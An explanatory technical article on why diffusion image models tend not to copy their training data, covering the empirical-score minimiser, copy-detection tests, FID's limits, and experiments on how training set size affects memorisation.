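# Why diffusion models tend not to memorise their training data

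## What is a diffusion model, and what counts as memorising?

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and generates new samples by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion work this way, and researchers have built similar models for audio, video and scientific data. Developers train a diffusion model on a finite collection of examples, and a model that satisfied the training objective perfectly could only reproduce those examples. But models trained on large collections mostly produce new images. Memorisation here means generating near-copies of individual training examples, and both machine-learning researchers and statistical physicists have studied why diffusion models tend to avoid it.

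### Adding noise and taking it away

To a computer an image is a list of d numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel, so d = 3,072. Write x for a clean image. A noisy version y comes from adding a random number to each of the d values:

y = x + σε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and σ is the noise level. The picture looks grainy at small σ and is no longer visible at large σ.

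Some models also shrink the image as they add noise. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) multiply the image by e^(−t) at diffusion time t and add noise of variance 1 − e^(−2t). At t = 0.01, where they compare losses, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.14 and looks like faint grain. This method differs from adding noise without shrinking only by a rescaling of the noisy image.

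A denoiser is the trained network's estimate of x given y. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the estimate x̂(y) with the smallest average squared error is their average, weighted by each image's probability given y.

Denoising matters because it gives access to the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy data. The density p_σ(y) describes how common each noisy image is, and the score is the direction in which a small change to y raises the log of that density fastest. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, build on an identity from the 1950s and 60s that connects the two:

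score = (x̂(y) − y) / σ²

The score is the denoised image minus the noisy image, divided by the noise variance. To derive this, note that the density of noisy images is a blend of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each possible clean image x. The gradient of a single bump is the bump multiplied by (x − y)/σ². Summing these gradients and dividing by the total density gives (x̂(y) − y)/σ², where x̂(y) is the weighted average of x. For a single pixel with noisy value 0.9, best estimate 0.7 and noise level 0.5, the score is (0.7 − 0.9)/0.25 = −0.8, so slightly darker values are more probable.

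Knowing the score is therefore equivalent to knowing the best denoiser. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's distribution and the true one is at most the denoiser's excess error summed over noise levels, with low noise levels weighted most. A network that denoised optimally at every level would therefore have learned the distribution of images, even though it was trained only to remove noise.

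Sampling runs the process backwards. The sampler starts from pure noise at a high σ, uses the network to estimate the clean image, moves the noisy image part of the way towards that estimate, lowers σ and repeats. Some samplers add a little fresh noise at each step and others are deterministic. A single big jump would produce a blur, because the best estimate from pure noise is the average of all images. With small steps, a rough layout forms first, followed by details consistent with it. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) uses 250 such steps.

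### The training loss and the network

The usual training loss goes by the name of denoising score matching. Take a training image, add noise, ask the network to predict the noise, and penalise the squared error. For n training images x₁ to xₙ,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ E‖ε_θ(xᵢ + σε, σ) − ε‖²

where θ stands for the network's parameters, ε_θ is its prediction of the noise, and E is an average over random draws of ε and σ. Subtracting σ times the predicted noise from the noisy image gives the denoised image, so predicting the noise, the clean image or the score is the same task with a different emphasis on each noise level.

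The sum covers only the n training images, so researchers also compute the same error on a test set of images the network never trained on. If the training loss keeps falling while the test loss rises, the network is fitting features specific to its training set.

The network in most of these experiments is a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position. The first half of a U-Net shrinks the image in stages, for example from 32 by 32 to 16 by 16 to 8 by 8, which lets its filters respond to larger structures. The second half scales the result back up, and skip connections carry fine detail across from the first half. The network has p parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. Bonnaire and colleagues used U-Nets with 1 to 16 million parameters, and Marion and Wu went up to 201 million.

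In one training step, the optimiser takes a batch of images, computes the loss on it and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With batches of 512, an epoch takes about 98 steps for 50,000 images and two steps for 1,000. This makes studies hard to compare when some measure training in epochs and others in steps. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) gave every training set the same number of epochs, up to 40,000, so their small sets received far fewer steps than their large ones. Bonnaire and colleagues measure training time τ in steps, so at a given τ their networks had seen each image in a small set more often than each image in a large one, at least for sets larger than a batch.

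A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to closely fit the training set's empirical score, which is the exact minimiser of the loss above. This depends on the dataset as well as the network, so the same U-Net may be overparameterised for a thousand faces but not for a million. Bonnaire and colleagues write the boundary as n*(p). A network with p parameters is expressive enough to memorise a training set of fewer than n*(p) images, but on a larger set it can only learn a smooth approximation of the empirical score, however long it trains.

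### How researchers detect a copy

Generated copies are rarely exact to the last pixel, so every study needs a rule for how close is close enough. The most common rule in the controlled experiments is a ratio test, which Gu and colleagues credit to Yoon, Choi and colleagues, in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*. Take a generated image and measure its Euclidean distance, pixel by pixel, to every training image. Let d₁ be the smallest distance and d₂ the second smallest. The image counts as a copy if

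d₁ / d₂ < 1/3

The test uses a ratio because a fixed cut-off on distance would treat different pictures unequally. A plain sky is close to many other plain skies without copying any of them, whereas a crowded street is far from every other picture. The ratio shows whether one training image is much nearer to the generated image than the second nearest is. The memorised fraction is the share of generated images that pass the test. Gu and colleagues compute it from 10,000 samples because they found that its variance becomes negligible at about that number.

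The value of one third is a convention. Gu and colleagues argue that it matches human judgement, but Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching*, use a much looser condition, flagging an image once d₂ exceeds 1.82 times d₁.

Near-duplicates in the training set can cause the test to miss copies. If the set holds two almost identical photographs of the same dog and the model reproduces one, the distances might be 1.0 and 1.1. The ratio would then be 0.91, and the copy would pass as new. For this reason, Falkiewicz and colleagues removed near-duplicates from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before testing. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reports that 3.25% of CIFAR-10 test images have a duplicate in the training or test set. These are nearly always altered versions and never exact copies,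 so a search for identical files would find none of them. Near-duplicates also make the test less reliable for repeated images, which are the ones a model sees most often.

Pixel distance can also miss copies, because a mirrored or slightly shifted image can be far from its original in pixel values while looking the same to a person. Data augmentation trains a model on flipped or otherwise altered versions of each image, so Gu and colleagues turned it off to keep this ambiguity out of their counts of memorised images.

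Copy-detection features handle altered copies better. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, trained a network called SSCD for content moderation, where platforms need to recognise a banned picture after someone has cropped it or added text. SSCD turns each image into a short list of numbers. Training makes these lists more similar for altered versions of one image (blurred, rotated, compressed, overlaid with emoji, or pasted into another image) and less similar for different images. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 for a perfect match. Marion and Wu count a generated image as a copy when its similarity to some training image exceeds 0.6.

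That threshold is also a convention. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.5 and reports false alarms among images with simple textures. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large text-to-image dataset, uses a stricter threshold of 0.75 for duplicates, yet images with entirely different underlying data and titles still scored 0.91 and 0.92. Memorised fractions from the ratio test and from SSCD are therefore different quantities, and a gap of a few percentage points between two studies may reflect only the choice of test.

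Both can miss partial copies. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows generated images that reproduce the same region of a training picture. Some score above 0.5 on SSCD and some below, depending only on how much the rest of the image varies. For copyright purposes, the copied region is what matters. Accordingly, *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) counts a generated image as a replication if it contains an object that appears identically in a training image, apart from minor alterations.

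They also explain why any single whole-image distance struggles with collages. If a generated picture combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another, a good detector should place it very near both. But distances obey the triangle inequality, so the two photographs would then have to be near each other, even though they share nothing. They instead split the feature list into chunks, compare the chunks separately and keep the best match. Most experiments on small images don't use anything so fine-grained, so their claims of zero copying apply only to whole images.

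### Novelty, fidelity and the trouble with FID

Marion and Wu distinguish novelty, the absence of copies, from fidelity, the closeness of the samples to the true distribution. The word "generalisation" often blurs the two, but it means achieving both. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but is useless, while one that reproduces its training images has high fidelity and no novelty.

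The standard measure of fidelity is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes generated and real images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records 2,048 features for each image. It then summarises each group by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features (the covariance describes how the features vary together) and compares the summaries:

FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_gΣ_r)^½)

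The subscripts g and r mark generated and real images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values are better, and zero means the two summaries are identical.

The FID calculation never matches a generated image to a particular training image. A model that picked training images at random would reproduce their mean and covariance almost exactly, so its FID against them would be close to zero. Gu and colleagues, who compute FID against the training set, trained a standard model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It reached an FID of 7.99, while 92% of its samples were copies. Under heavy weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the parameters, copies fell to about 1% and FID rose to 63.78. The penalty probably also damaged the images, so this is not a clean comparison, but a reader who saw only the two FIDs would choose the model that copied.

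Ranking models by FID can therefore reward copying. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) analyses a public image generation competition in which almost all the disqualified entries had memorised the training set on purpose. Among the 500 legitimate models, those with better FIDs tended to produce images closer to the training images. Some of that correlation would be expected without copying, since good samples of faces or dogs should resemble real ones.

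Comparing with test images instead helps when n is small, because a model that can only reproduce a hundred faces will not match the variety of ten thousand unseen ones. The advantage fades with more data. Training and test images come from the same distribution, so a large training set has a similar mean and covariance to the test set, and so does a set of copied training images. Marion and Wu measured FID against both training and test images as their U-Nets went from producing new images to producing copies, and found little or no difference between the two scores throughout.

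Some metrics judge samples one by one; *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (2023) proposes one that flags the generated images most likely to be copies. Researchers more often report two numbers together. Bonnaire and colleagues generate 10,000 images at successive points in training, then compute their FID against test images and the fraction that fails the one-third test for novelty. They take a low FID with a fraction of zero as evidence of generalisation, and a rising fraction with a flat FID as evidence that memorisation has begun.

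## Why would a perfectly trained diffusion model only copy?

The training loss has an exact minimiser, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra without training a network. Sampling with this minimiser returns the training images, whatever the size or content of the training set. A diffusion model that generates new images therefore cannot have reached the minimum of its loss.

### The minimiser of the loss

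At noise level σ, every noisy image the network receives in training is one of the n training images plus Gaussian noise. The density of these noisy images is a mixture of n Gaussian bumps of width σ, one centred on each training image. The loss depends on the true distribution only through those n images.

For a noisy image y, the best denoiser is again a probability-weighted average, now taken over the n training images only. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, derive it by splitting the loss into a separate minimisation for each possible y and setting the derivative to zero:

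x̂(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y) xᵢ, where wᵢ(y) = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

The weight wᵢ(y) is the probability that y came from the training image xᵢ. It falls as the squared distance between them grows, and the denominator makes the n weights sum to 1. Subtracting y from x̂(y) and dividing by σ² gives the empirical score.

At high noise levels the differences in distance are small compared with σ², so all the weights are close to 1/n and the denoiser returns roughly the average training image. Karras and colleagues computed the formula for CIFAR-10 and found that its output approaches the dataset mean as the noise increases. At low noise levels the nearest training image has nearly all the weight, so the denoiser returns that image.

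### A training set of two points

The formula is easiest to follow with "images" of a single pixel. Take two training points, −1 and +1, and a noisy value y = 0.3 at noise level σ = 0.5. The squared distances are 1.69 to −1 and 0.49 to +1. Their difference, 1.2, divided by 2σ² = 0.5 is 2.4, so +1 is e^2.4 ≈ 11 times as probable as −1. The weights are 0.92 and 0.08, and the denoised value is 0.92 − 0.08, or 0.83 after rounding. For this dataset the whole formula simplifies to

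x̂(y) = tanh(y/σ²)

and tanh(0.3/0.25) = 0.83. At σ = 0.2 the same noisy value gives tanh(7.5), which is 1 to five decimal places. The point +1 is now over three million times as probable as −1.

Suppose the two points were drawn from a standard normal distribution. The best denoiser for that distribution is y/(1 + σ²), which shrinks the noisy value slightly towards the mean of 0. It gives 0.24 at σ = 0.5 and 0.29 at σ = 0.2. The scores from the two denoisers also point in opposite directions. At σ = 0.5 the empirical score is (0.83 − 0.3)/0.25 ≈ 2.1, which points up towards the training point, while the population score is (0.24 − 0.3)/0.25 = −0.24, which points down.

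### From noise to a training image

A deterministic sampler that lowers the noise level from σ to σ′ replaces y with a blend of y and the denoised value:

y′ = (σ′/σ) y + (1 − σ′/σ) x̂(y)

Suppose sampling starts at y = 0.3 and σ = 0.5. A step to σ′ = 0.2 with the empirical denoiser gives 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.62. The denoised value there is 1, so the last step, to zero noise, ends at 1, which is a training point. The same two steps with the population denoiser end at 0.25, which is an ordinary draw from a normal distribution and not a training point.

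*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) describes the mechanism as positive feedback. Each training image pulls on the sample in proportion to its weight. As the sample moves closer to one image, that image's weight rises, which strengthens the pull and brings the sample closer still. The falling noise level adds to the effect, because a given difference in distance changes the weights more when σ² is small. One weight soon reaches almost exactly 1, and the sampler then moves towards that training image.

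Small random fluctuations can determine which image the sampler reaches. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) analyses the same two-point dataset with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. While σ is above about 1.19, the midpoint between −1 and +1 is stable, so a sample that drifts away tends to return. Below that level, the midpoint is unstable and two new resting positions appear, which move towards the training points as the noise falls. Fluctuations around this transition almost entirely determine the outcome, because earlier ones die out and later ones are too small to move the sample to the other side. The equation for the resting positions closely resembles one that physicists use for a magnet that acquires a north and a south pole as it cools.

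The same conclusion holds for n images in any dimension. Sampling with the exact score of a noised distribution reverses the noising and recovers the original distribution. For the empirical score, that is the training set, with probability 1/n on each image. In practice, samplers often stop slightly above zero noise, and Li, Chen and Li (2024) prove in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model* that the output is then very close to a randomly chosen training image with faint Gaussian noise added. Gu and colleagues sampled with the closed-form score on CIFAR-10 and got replicas of training images, whereas a standard network trained on the same data produced new ones.

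A network can copy without exactly minimising its training loss. *Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a 2022 proof by Pidstrigach that, with perfect sampling, any score sufficiently close to the empirical one also recovers the training data.

### How many images would prevent the collapse?

With more training images, the Gaussian bumps overlap more and the empirical score comes closer to the population score, but very slowly in high dimensions. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) calculated the point in sampling at which a single training image dominates the empirical score, which they call the collapse. Before the collapse, the empirical and population scores nearly agree and the sampler behaves like an ideal model. After it, the sample moves towards one particular training image. A larger n delays the collapse to a lower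 noise level, σ_C. If σ_C were so low that the remaining noise was invisible, a sampler could stop just above it and produce a new, clean-looking image.

Their argument compares volumes. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise of level σ places almost every noisy copy of an image at a distance close to σ√d from it, so each training image has a cloud of noisy versions around it whose volume grows as σ^d. Suppose that the true distribution is Gaussian with standard deviation s in every dimension. Adding noise gives a standard deviation of √(s² + σ²), so typical noisy images from the true distribution occupy a volume proportional to (s² + σ²)^(d/2). At low noise the n clouds are separate islands inside this region. They fill it when

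n σ^d = (s² + σ²)^(d/2)

and solving for σ gives the collapse level:

σ_C = s / √(n^(2/d) − 1)

Biroli and colleagues give an equivalent form of this result, the collapse time t_C = ½ log(1 + s²/(n^(2/d) − 1)), for a process that also shrinks the images. Extra data has so little effect because of the exponent 2/d. The table below applies the formula to three values of d, the last of which is CIFAR-10's.

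| Dimension d | σ_C with 50,000 images | Images needed for σ_C = s | Images needed for σ_C = s/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.72 s | about 1,000 | about 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 2.0 s | about 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 3,072 | 11.9 s | about 10⁴⁶² | about 10³⁰⁷⁹ |

With 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, the collapse happens when the noise is still about 11.9 times as strong as the signal. With five billion images, a hundred thousand times as many, the ratio would fall only to 8.3. For the collapse to stay at the same noise level as the dimension increases, the number of images has to grow exponentially with the dimension.

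These figures overstate the problem for real images, whose pixels are far from independent Gaussians because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If the data filled only an m-dimensional flat subspace, the same volume argument would apply within that subspace, and m would replace d in the exponent. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) derives collapse times for data of this kind, with m a fixed fraction of d. The number of images needed still grows exponentially, but with the number of ways the data can vary instead of the number of pixels. Nobody knows that number precisely for photographs. With m = 100, going by the table's second row, it would take about 10¹⁵ images even to delay the collapse until noise and signal are equal.

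Biroli and colleagues also tested the theory on real images, estimating the volumes from the data instead of assuming a Gaussian. They trained U-Nets on two-class subsets such as pandas and seashores, with 2,000 images from ImageNet or 200 from LSUN, a collection of larger photographs. With larger sets, the networks could not represent the empirical score at low noise. To locate the collapse, they ran the sampler down to a chosen noise level, duplicated the half-finished image, continued the two copies with separate random noise, and recorded how often both ended on the same training image. They also recorded when the training image nearest to the sample changed for the last time. The two measurements agreed with each other and with the predicted collapse. The experiments confirm where the collapse happens for small training sets, but they don't test the exponential growth on real images.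 The evidence for that growth comes from the calculation and from simulations with Gaussian data.

With exponentially many training images, the empirical score would be close to the population score, but Li and colleagues argue that the sampler would still copy. They prove that its output distribution would then be close to the true one, even though each output would still be a training image plus a little noise. The standard guarantees for diffusion models bound only the distance between distributions, so they do not rule out copying. This objection matters less than it first appears, because if the output distribution closely matches the noised true distribution, the clouds of noise around the training images must overlap heavily, and nobody could tell which image an output came from.

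### Why overfitting can be harmless in supervised learning

In supervised learning a model predicts a label from an input, such as the price of a house from its size and location. The labels usually contain random errors. Large neural networks often fit every training label exactly, including the errors, and still predict well on new inputs, which researchers call benign overfitting. Statisticians had long expected a model flexible enough to fit the errors to predict badly.

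In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) explain how overfitting can be harmless in the best-understood case, very wide networks that behave like kernel methods (which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs). The fitted function has a smooth part, which captures the real pattern, and narrow spikes at the training inputs, which fit the errors in the training data. In high dimensions a new input almost never falls on a spike, so the spikes do almost no harm.

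A regression loss depends only on the function's values at the n training inputs, so many functions fit perfectly, and training can arrive at one that is smooth in between. The denoising loss depends on the function's values everywhere, because Gaussian noise can move a training image to any point in the space. *Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models* points out that the denoising loss therefore has only one minimiser, the empirical score, so no better-behaved function has an equally low loss.

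The minimum loss is not zero either, as Marion and Wu point out. In the two-point example at σ = 0.5, a noisy value of 0.3 came from −1 about 8% of the time, and no denoiser can identify those cases. But Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that in high dimensions, with n roughly proportional to d, this uncertainty is exponentially small, since a noisy image almost always identifies the training image behind it. Stopping training early often helps in supervised learning because the last stage of training fits random errors in the labels. The denoising targets have so little randomness left that any benefit from stopping a diffusion model early must have a different cause.

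Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, prove that the incompatibility does not depend on the network. The core of the argument is visible at y = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, where the training loss favours an output of 0.83 and the true distribution favours 0.24. No single output is close to both, and the best compromise, 0.54, is off by 0.30 either way. A model can have a small error on both the training set and the true distribution only if the two scores are themselves close, and that takes exponentially many images. For a common weighting of the loss, their theorem requires

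n ≥ (8σ√d)^(−m/2)

where σ is now the lowest noise level in training and m is the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of independent directions in which it varies. The bound is very sensitive to σ. With d = 3,072 and m = 100, it requires more than 10¹⁷ images at σ = 0.001 but only about 400 at σ = 0.002, the level at which the sampler of Karras and colleagues takes its last step to zero. The theorem therefore establishes the exponential form of the requirement more firmly than it establishes a number for any particular image model.

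Farghly and colleagues also compared regression with denoising, using small networks whose first layer is random and fixed. As the network grew, the regression error on new data fell, rose to a peak near the size at which the network could just fit the training set, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. In the denoising task, the error fell once, then rose and stayed high. A larger network came closer to the empirical score and so moved further from the population score.

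In Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues' kernel model, a very low training loss does not by itself mean copying. Partway through training, the model fits the training set with narrow bumps around each image's cloud of noisy versions. The sampler's path misses these bumps, so the outputs are not copies. But the smooth part of the function, which steers the sampler, has by then lost the structure of the data and become the score of pure noise, so the outputs are useless. The model reaches the empirical score and starts to copy only much later in training. This kind of model is a poor stand-in for a U-Net, because it can at best generate a Gaussian approximation of its data, even when training stops at the ideal time. However, it shows that a model can overfit without copying and still fail to generalise.

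Real diffusion models produce good new images from training sets that are far from exponentially large, and Bonnaire and colleagues note that copying disappears long before n reaches such sizes. These models must therefore miss the minimum of their loss. An untrained network misses it too, but most ways of missing it produce noise or blur. To generalise in the two-point example, a network would have to answer 0.24 when 0.83 minimises the loss, even though 0.5 would give a lower loss than 0.24. Why do the errors of trained networks take them towards the true distribution?

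## How does copying change as the training set grows?

Trained networks copy their training data when the set is small enough, and stop as it grows. Any explanation of why their errors are useful has to account for this change, so researchers have measured it by training the same network on sets of different sizes.

### Counting copies on CIFAR-10

Gu and colleagues trained EDM, the model and training recipe of Karras and colleagues, without labels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They found no copies among its samples at any point in training, even after 12,000 epochs, three times the usual length. When they trained on smaller subsets for the usual 4,000 epochs, the memorised fraction stayed close to zero with 20,000 or 10,000 images but was noticeable with 5,000 or 2,000.

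Longer training produced more copies. The main experiments used a shallower U-Net trained for 40,000 epochs and recorded the highest memorised fraction it reached. The step counts below are based on the batch size of 512.

| Training images n | Memorised fraction | Training steps (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1% | 80,000 |
| 2,000 | 60.9% | 160,000 |
| 3,000 | 34.6% | 230,000 |
| 4,000 | 17.1% | 310,000 |
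| 5,000 | 9.0% | 390,000 |

To compare models by a single number, they define effective model memorisation, or EMM, as the largest training set on which a model still behaves much like the empirical score:

EMM = the largest n for which E[memorised fraction] ≥ 1 − ζ

The average E is over random training sets of size n, and they set ζ to 0.1, so at least 90% of a model's samples must be copies on average. They estimate the EMM by training at several sizes and interpolating between the last result above 90% and the first below it. The EMM is about 1,000 for the U-Net in the table. Near-total copying ends at the EMM, but some copying continues at much larger sizes. At five times the EMM, 9% of samples are still copies.

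| What varies | Setting | EMM |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 pixels | about 1,000 |
| | 16 × 16 | slightly above 4,000 |
| | 8 × 8 | about 8,000 |
| Resolution, faces | 64 × 64 | 500 to 1,000 |
| | 32 × 32 | about 4,000 |
| | 16 × 16 | 8,000 to 10,000 |
| Width, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times the default (219 million parameters) | about 5,000 |
| Depth, CIFAR-10 | 6 times the default (138 million parameters) | 1,000 to 2,000 |

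A network that matched the empirical score exactly would copy at every resolution, so the effect of resolution must come from how closely the network can approximate that score. A set of 1,000 images at 32 × 32 contains about as many pixel values as 4,000 images at 16 × 16, roughly three million. These similar totals would fit the hypothesis of Yoon and colleagues that copying stops when a network runs out of capacity, although the set of 8,000 images at 8 × 8 contains only half as many values.

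The EMM rose steadily with width. With depth, it rose as Gu and colleagues went from two to six residual blocks per resolution (groups of layers that add their input to their output), then fell as they went on to twelve. Parameter count alone therefore does not determine how much a network copies. Two standard U-Nets trained on the same 1,000 images also copied at different rates, one in over 90% of its samples and the other in about 45%. The first still copied in over 90% of its samples with only one of its nine skip connections, provided that connection was at full resolution.

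The content of the images mattered less. With 1,000 images, the memorised fraction was 94.6% when they came from two CIFAR-10 classes and 92.3% when they came from five. The effect of some training settings depended on the size of the training set. A weight decay of 0.01 lowered the fraction from 92.1% to 89.1% with 1,000 images, but from 60.9% to 35.9% with 2,000. An EMM therefore applies only to a particular combination of network, dataset and training procedure, and 1,000 is not a general threshold for 32 × 32 images.

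### Set size or number of passes?

Gu and colleagues trained for the same number of epochs at each training set size n, so the larger sets got more steps. More steps usually lead to more copying, but they still found that copying declined as n grew. Their 50,000-image run is harder to interpret because it stopped at 12,000 epochs. Copying had not begun by then, but it might have begun with longer training.

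Fixing the number of training steps can instead exaggerate the decline in copying. Pan and Kern (2026), in *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models*, trained U-Nets on sets of 64 to 32,768 128 × 128 maps of hydrogen gas from simulated universes. They counted a generated map as a copy if it was closer to some training map than 95% of the training maps were to their nearest neighbours. For their middle-sized U-Net, the fraction of generated maps that were not copies rose from 0.338 with 512 training maps to 1 with 1,024. For a network twice as wide, it rose from 0.174 to 0.836 over the same range.

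Every run lasted 200,000 steps with batches of 32, or 12,500 passes over 512 maps, 6,250 over 1,024 and only about 195 over 32,768. Pan and Kern acknowledge that the location of the transition partly reflects this choice. They also trained on only one random set of maps at each size, so the exact fractions could change with a different set. Their experiment confirms that the change from copies to new samples also happens with data other than photographs, but it cannot separate the effect of doubling the number of maps from the effect of halving the passes over each one. Gu and colleagues' results can, because they kept the number of passes constant and copying still fell by a third between 1,000 and 2,000 images.

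### Novel but wrong

Models can stop copying before they generate accurate new samples. Pan and Kern trained a second group of models that took the density of matter in the universe as an input. With 64 training maps, the samples were near-copies, so their overall statistics matched those of real maps. With 1,024, the samples were no longer copies, but they lacked about a third of the large-scale structure, and the distribution of their pixel values was further from that of real maps than at any other size tested.

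Cosmologists need generated maps to lead to the right conclusions about the universe. Pan and Kern generated 64 maps for each of 32 requested densities, used a separate network to estimate the density from each map, and checked whether the middle 68% of the estimates contained the requested density. It did in 27 of the 32 cases for real maps. For generated maps, it did in 9 cases with 64 training maps, 15 with 1,024 and 25 with 4,096. The copying model was right on average, but its samples varied too little, so its ranges were misleadingly narrow.

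The pattern is similar for photographs. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) trained U-Nets of four sizes on 10 to 100,000 ImageNet images. For each combination of network size and set size, they trained four networks, each on its own random set. They measured how much a generated image reveals about which training set its network had. This quantity is large when networks copy and zero when they have all learned the same distribution. They estimated a critical set size n_c for each network from how the quantity falls as n grows.

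About half of the samples were copies when the training set had n_c/4 images, and none were copies just above n_c. FID, where lower is better, first fell as n grew, since copies of a larger set cover more of the distribution. It then rose to a local peak just after copying stopped, where the samples were new but blurred, and fell again as n grew further. Pai and colleagues find the same turning point in a simplified model that learns only the covariance of its data. When there are fewer images than dimensions (n < d), some directions have no estimated variance. Once n reaches d, every direction has some, but the smallest estimates are close to zero.

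They also tested whether the pattern could predict new results. Using fits to only the three smaller networks, they forecast the results for the largest network on 250,000 images, beyond the range of the fits in both network size and n. They correctly predicted no copying, and the FID came within 15% of the forecast.

In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) found that near the transition a model can generate the same new image repeatedly, even though nothing like it is in the training set. They call these images spurious patterns, a term from associative memories, which are networks that store patterns as low points of an energy surface and recall them by moving downhill. An overloaded memory develops extra low points that match no stored pattern. In one example, a model was trained on clothing photographs that included shirts with two sleeves and shirts with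 none, and it repeatedly generated the same shirt with one sleeve.

In the two-point dataset, for example, the empirical score moves samples from the midpoint to one of the training points as the noise falls. A network that cannot represent this split could keep sending samples to the midpoint, which is not a training point. Pham and colleagues trained models on points from a circle. With 2 training points, they saw isolated low points at the data. New low points appeared away from the data at about 9 training points, and a continuous ring at 1,000.

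For images, Pham and colleagues trained models at 38 set sizes on each of four datasets and generated four times as many images as each training set contained. They counted a generated image as memorised if it was close to a training example, and as spurious if it was close only to other generated images. On all four datasets, the spurious fraction rose as memorisation declined, then fell once most samples were unique. The size of this peak is less certain than its existence, because they set the distance thresholds from histograms and could detect a spurious pattern only if the model generated it at least twice. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) found more spurious patterns near the peak after doubling the number of generated images, though the peak stayed in the same place. With a wider U-Net, the whole transition moved to larger training sets.

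### Two training sets, one face

Beyond the transition, the choice of training images matters little. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of face photographs, then trained pairs of U-Nets on it. The two networks in each pair had training sets of the same size, from 1 to 100,000 images in factors of ten, with no images in common. The researchers then started both samplers from the same noise.

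When trained on up to 100 images, each network returned a face from its own training set. With 1,000, the output resembled a training face but was distorted in places. With 100,000, both networks produced nearly the same face, and it did not resemble anyone in either set. Results were similar with photographs of bedrooms and with a network that was not a U-Net.

At 100,000 images the training and test errors also matched at every noise level, which usually indicates that a network is not overfitting. But each error is an average over many images, so two networks with equal errors can still be wrong in different places. One might blur hair and the other backgrounds, and they would then generate different faces. To generate the same face, the two networks must agree at every step from noise to image, because an early difference changes the input to all later steps.

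The agreement measures one of two parts of a denoiser's error. Let x̂_S be the denoiser that results from training on a random set S, x̄ the average of x̂_S over all such sets, and x̂* the best denoiser for the true distribution. For any noisy image y,

E‖x̂_S(y) − x̂*(y)‖² = ‖x̄(y) − x̂*(y)‖² + E‖x̂_S(y) − x̄(y)‖²

The last term is the variance, which is how much the result depends on the particular training images. The term before it is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over training sets. For two independent training sets, the expected squared difference between the denoisers is twice the variance and does not involve x̂*. The experiment can therefore be run on photographs, for which nobody knows x̂*, but it cannot detect bias. Two networks that always returned the average face would agree perfectly and have matching training and test errors, yet neither would have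 learned the distribution of faces.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues explicitly use "generalisation" to mean low variance alone, a weaker condition than novelty and fidelity together. Their evidence against a large bias is that the faces look realistic, plus tests on artificial images whose best denoiser is known. In those tests they also found that the networks have a built-in preference for certain wave-like patterns.

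### Why do separately trained networks agree?

In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) on separate halves of a set of 60,000 faces. Images generated from the same noise were more similar to each other, across both the halves and the kinds of network, than to their nearest training images. The paper attributes much of this agreement to the mean and covariance of the data, which are nearly the same in any two large samples of faces.

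They then computed what a linear denoiser would generate from the same noise. This denoiser is optimal for Gaussian data and uses only the mean and covariance. Along a direction in which the images have variance λ, it keeps a share λ/(λ + σ²) of a noisy image's deviation from the mean. Its samples were almost identical for the two halves and looked similar to those of the neural networks. So a denoiser can have almost no variance between training sets while learning only a crude approximation of faces.

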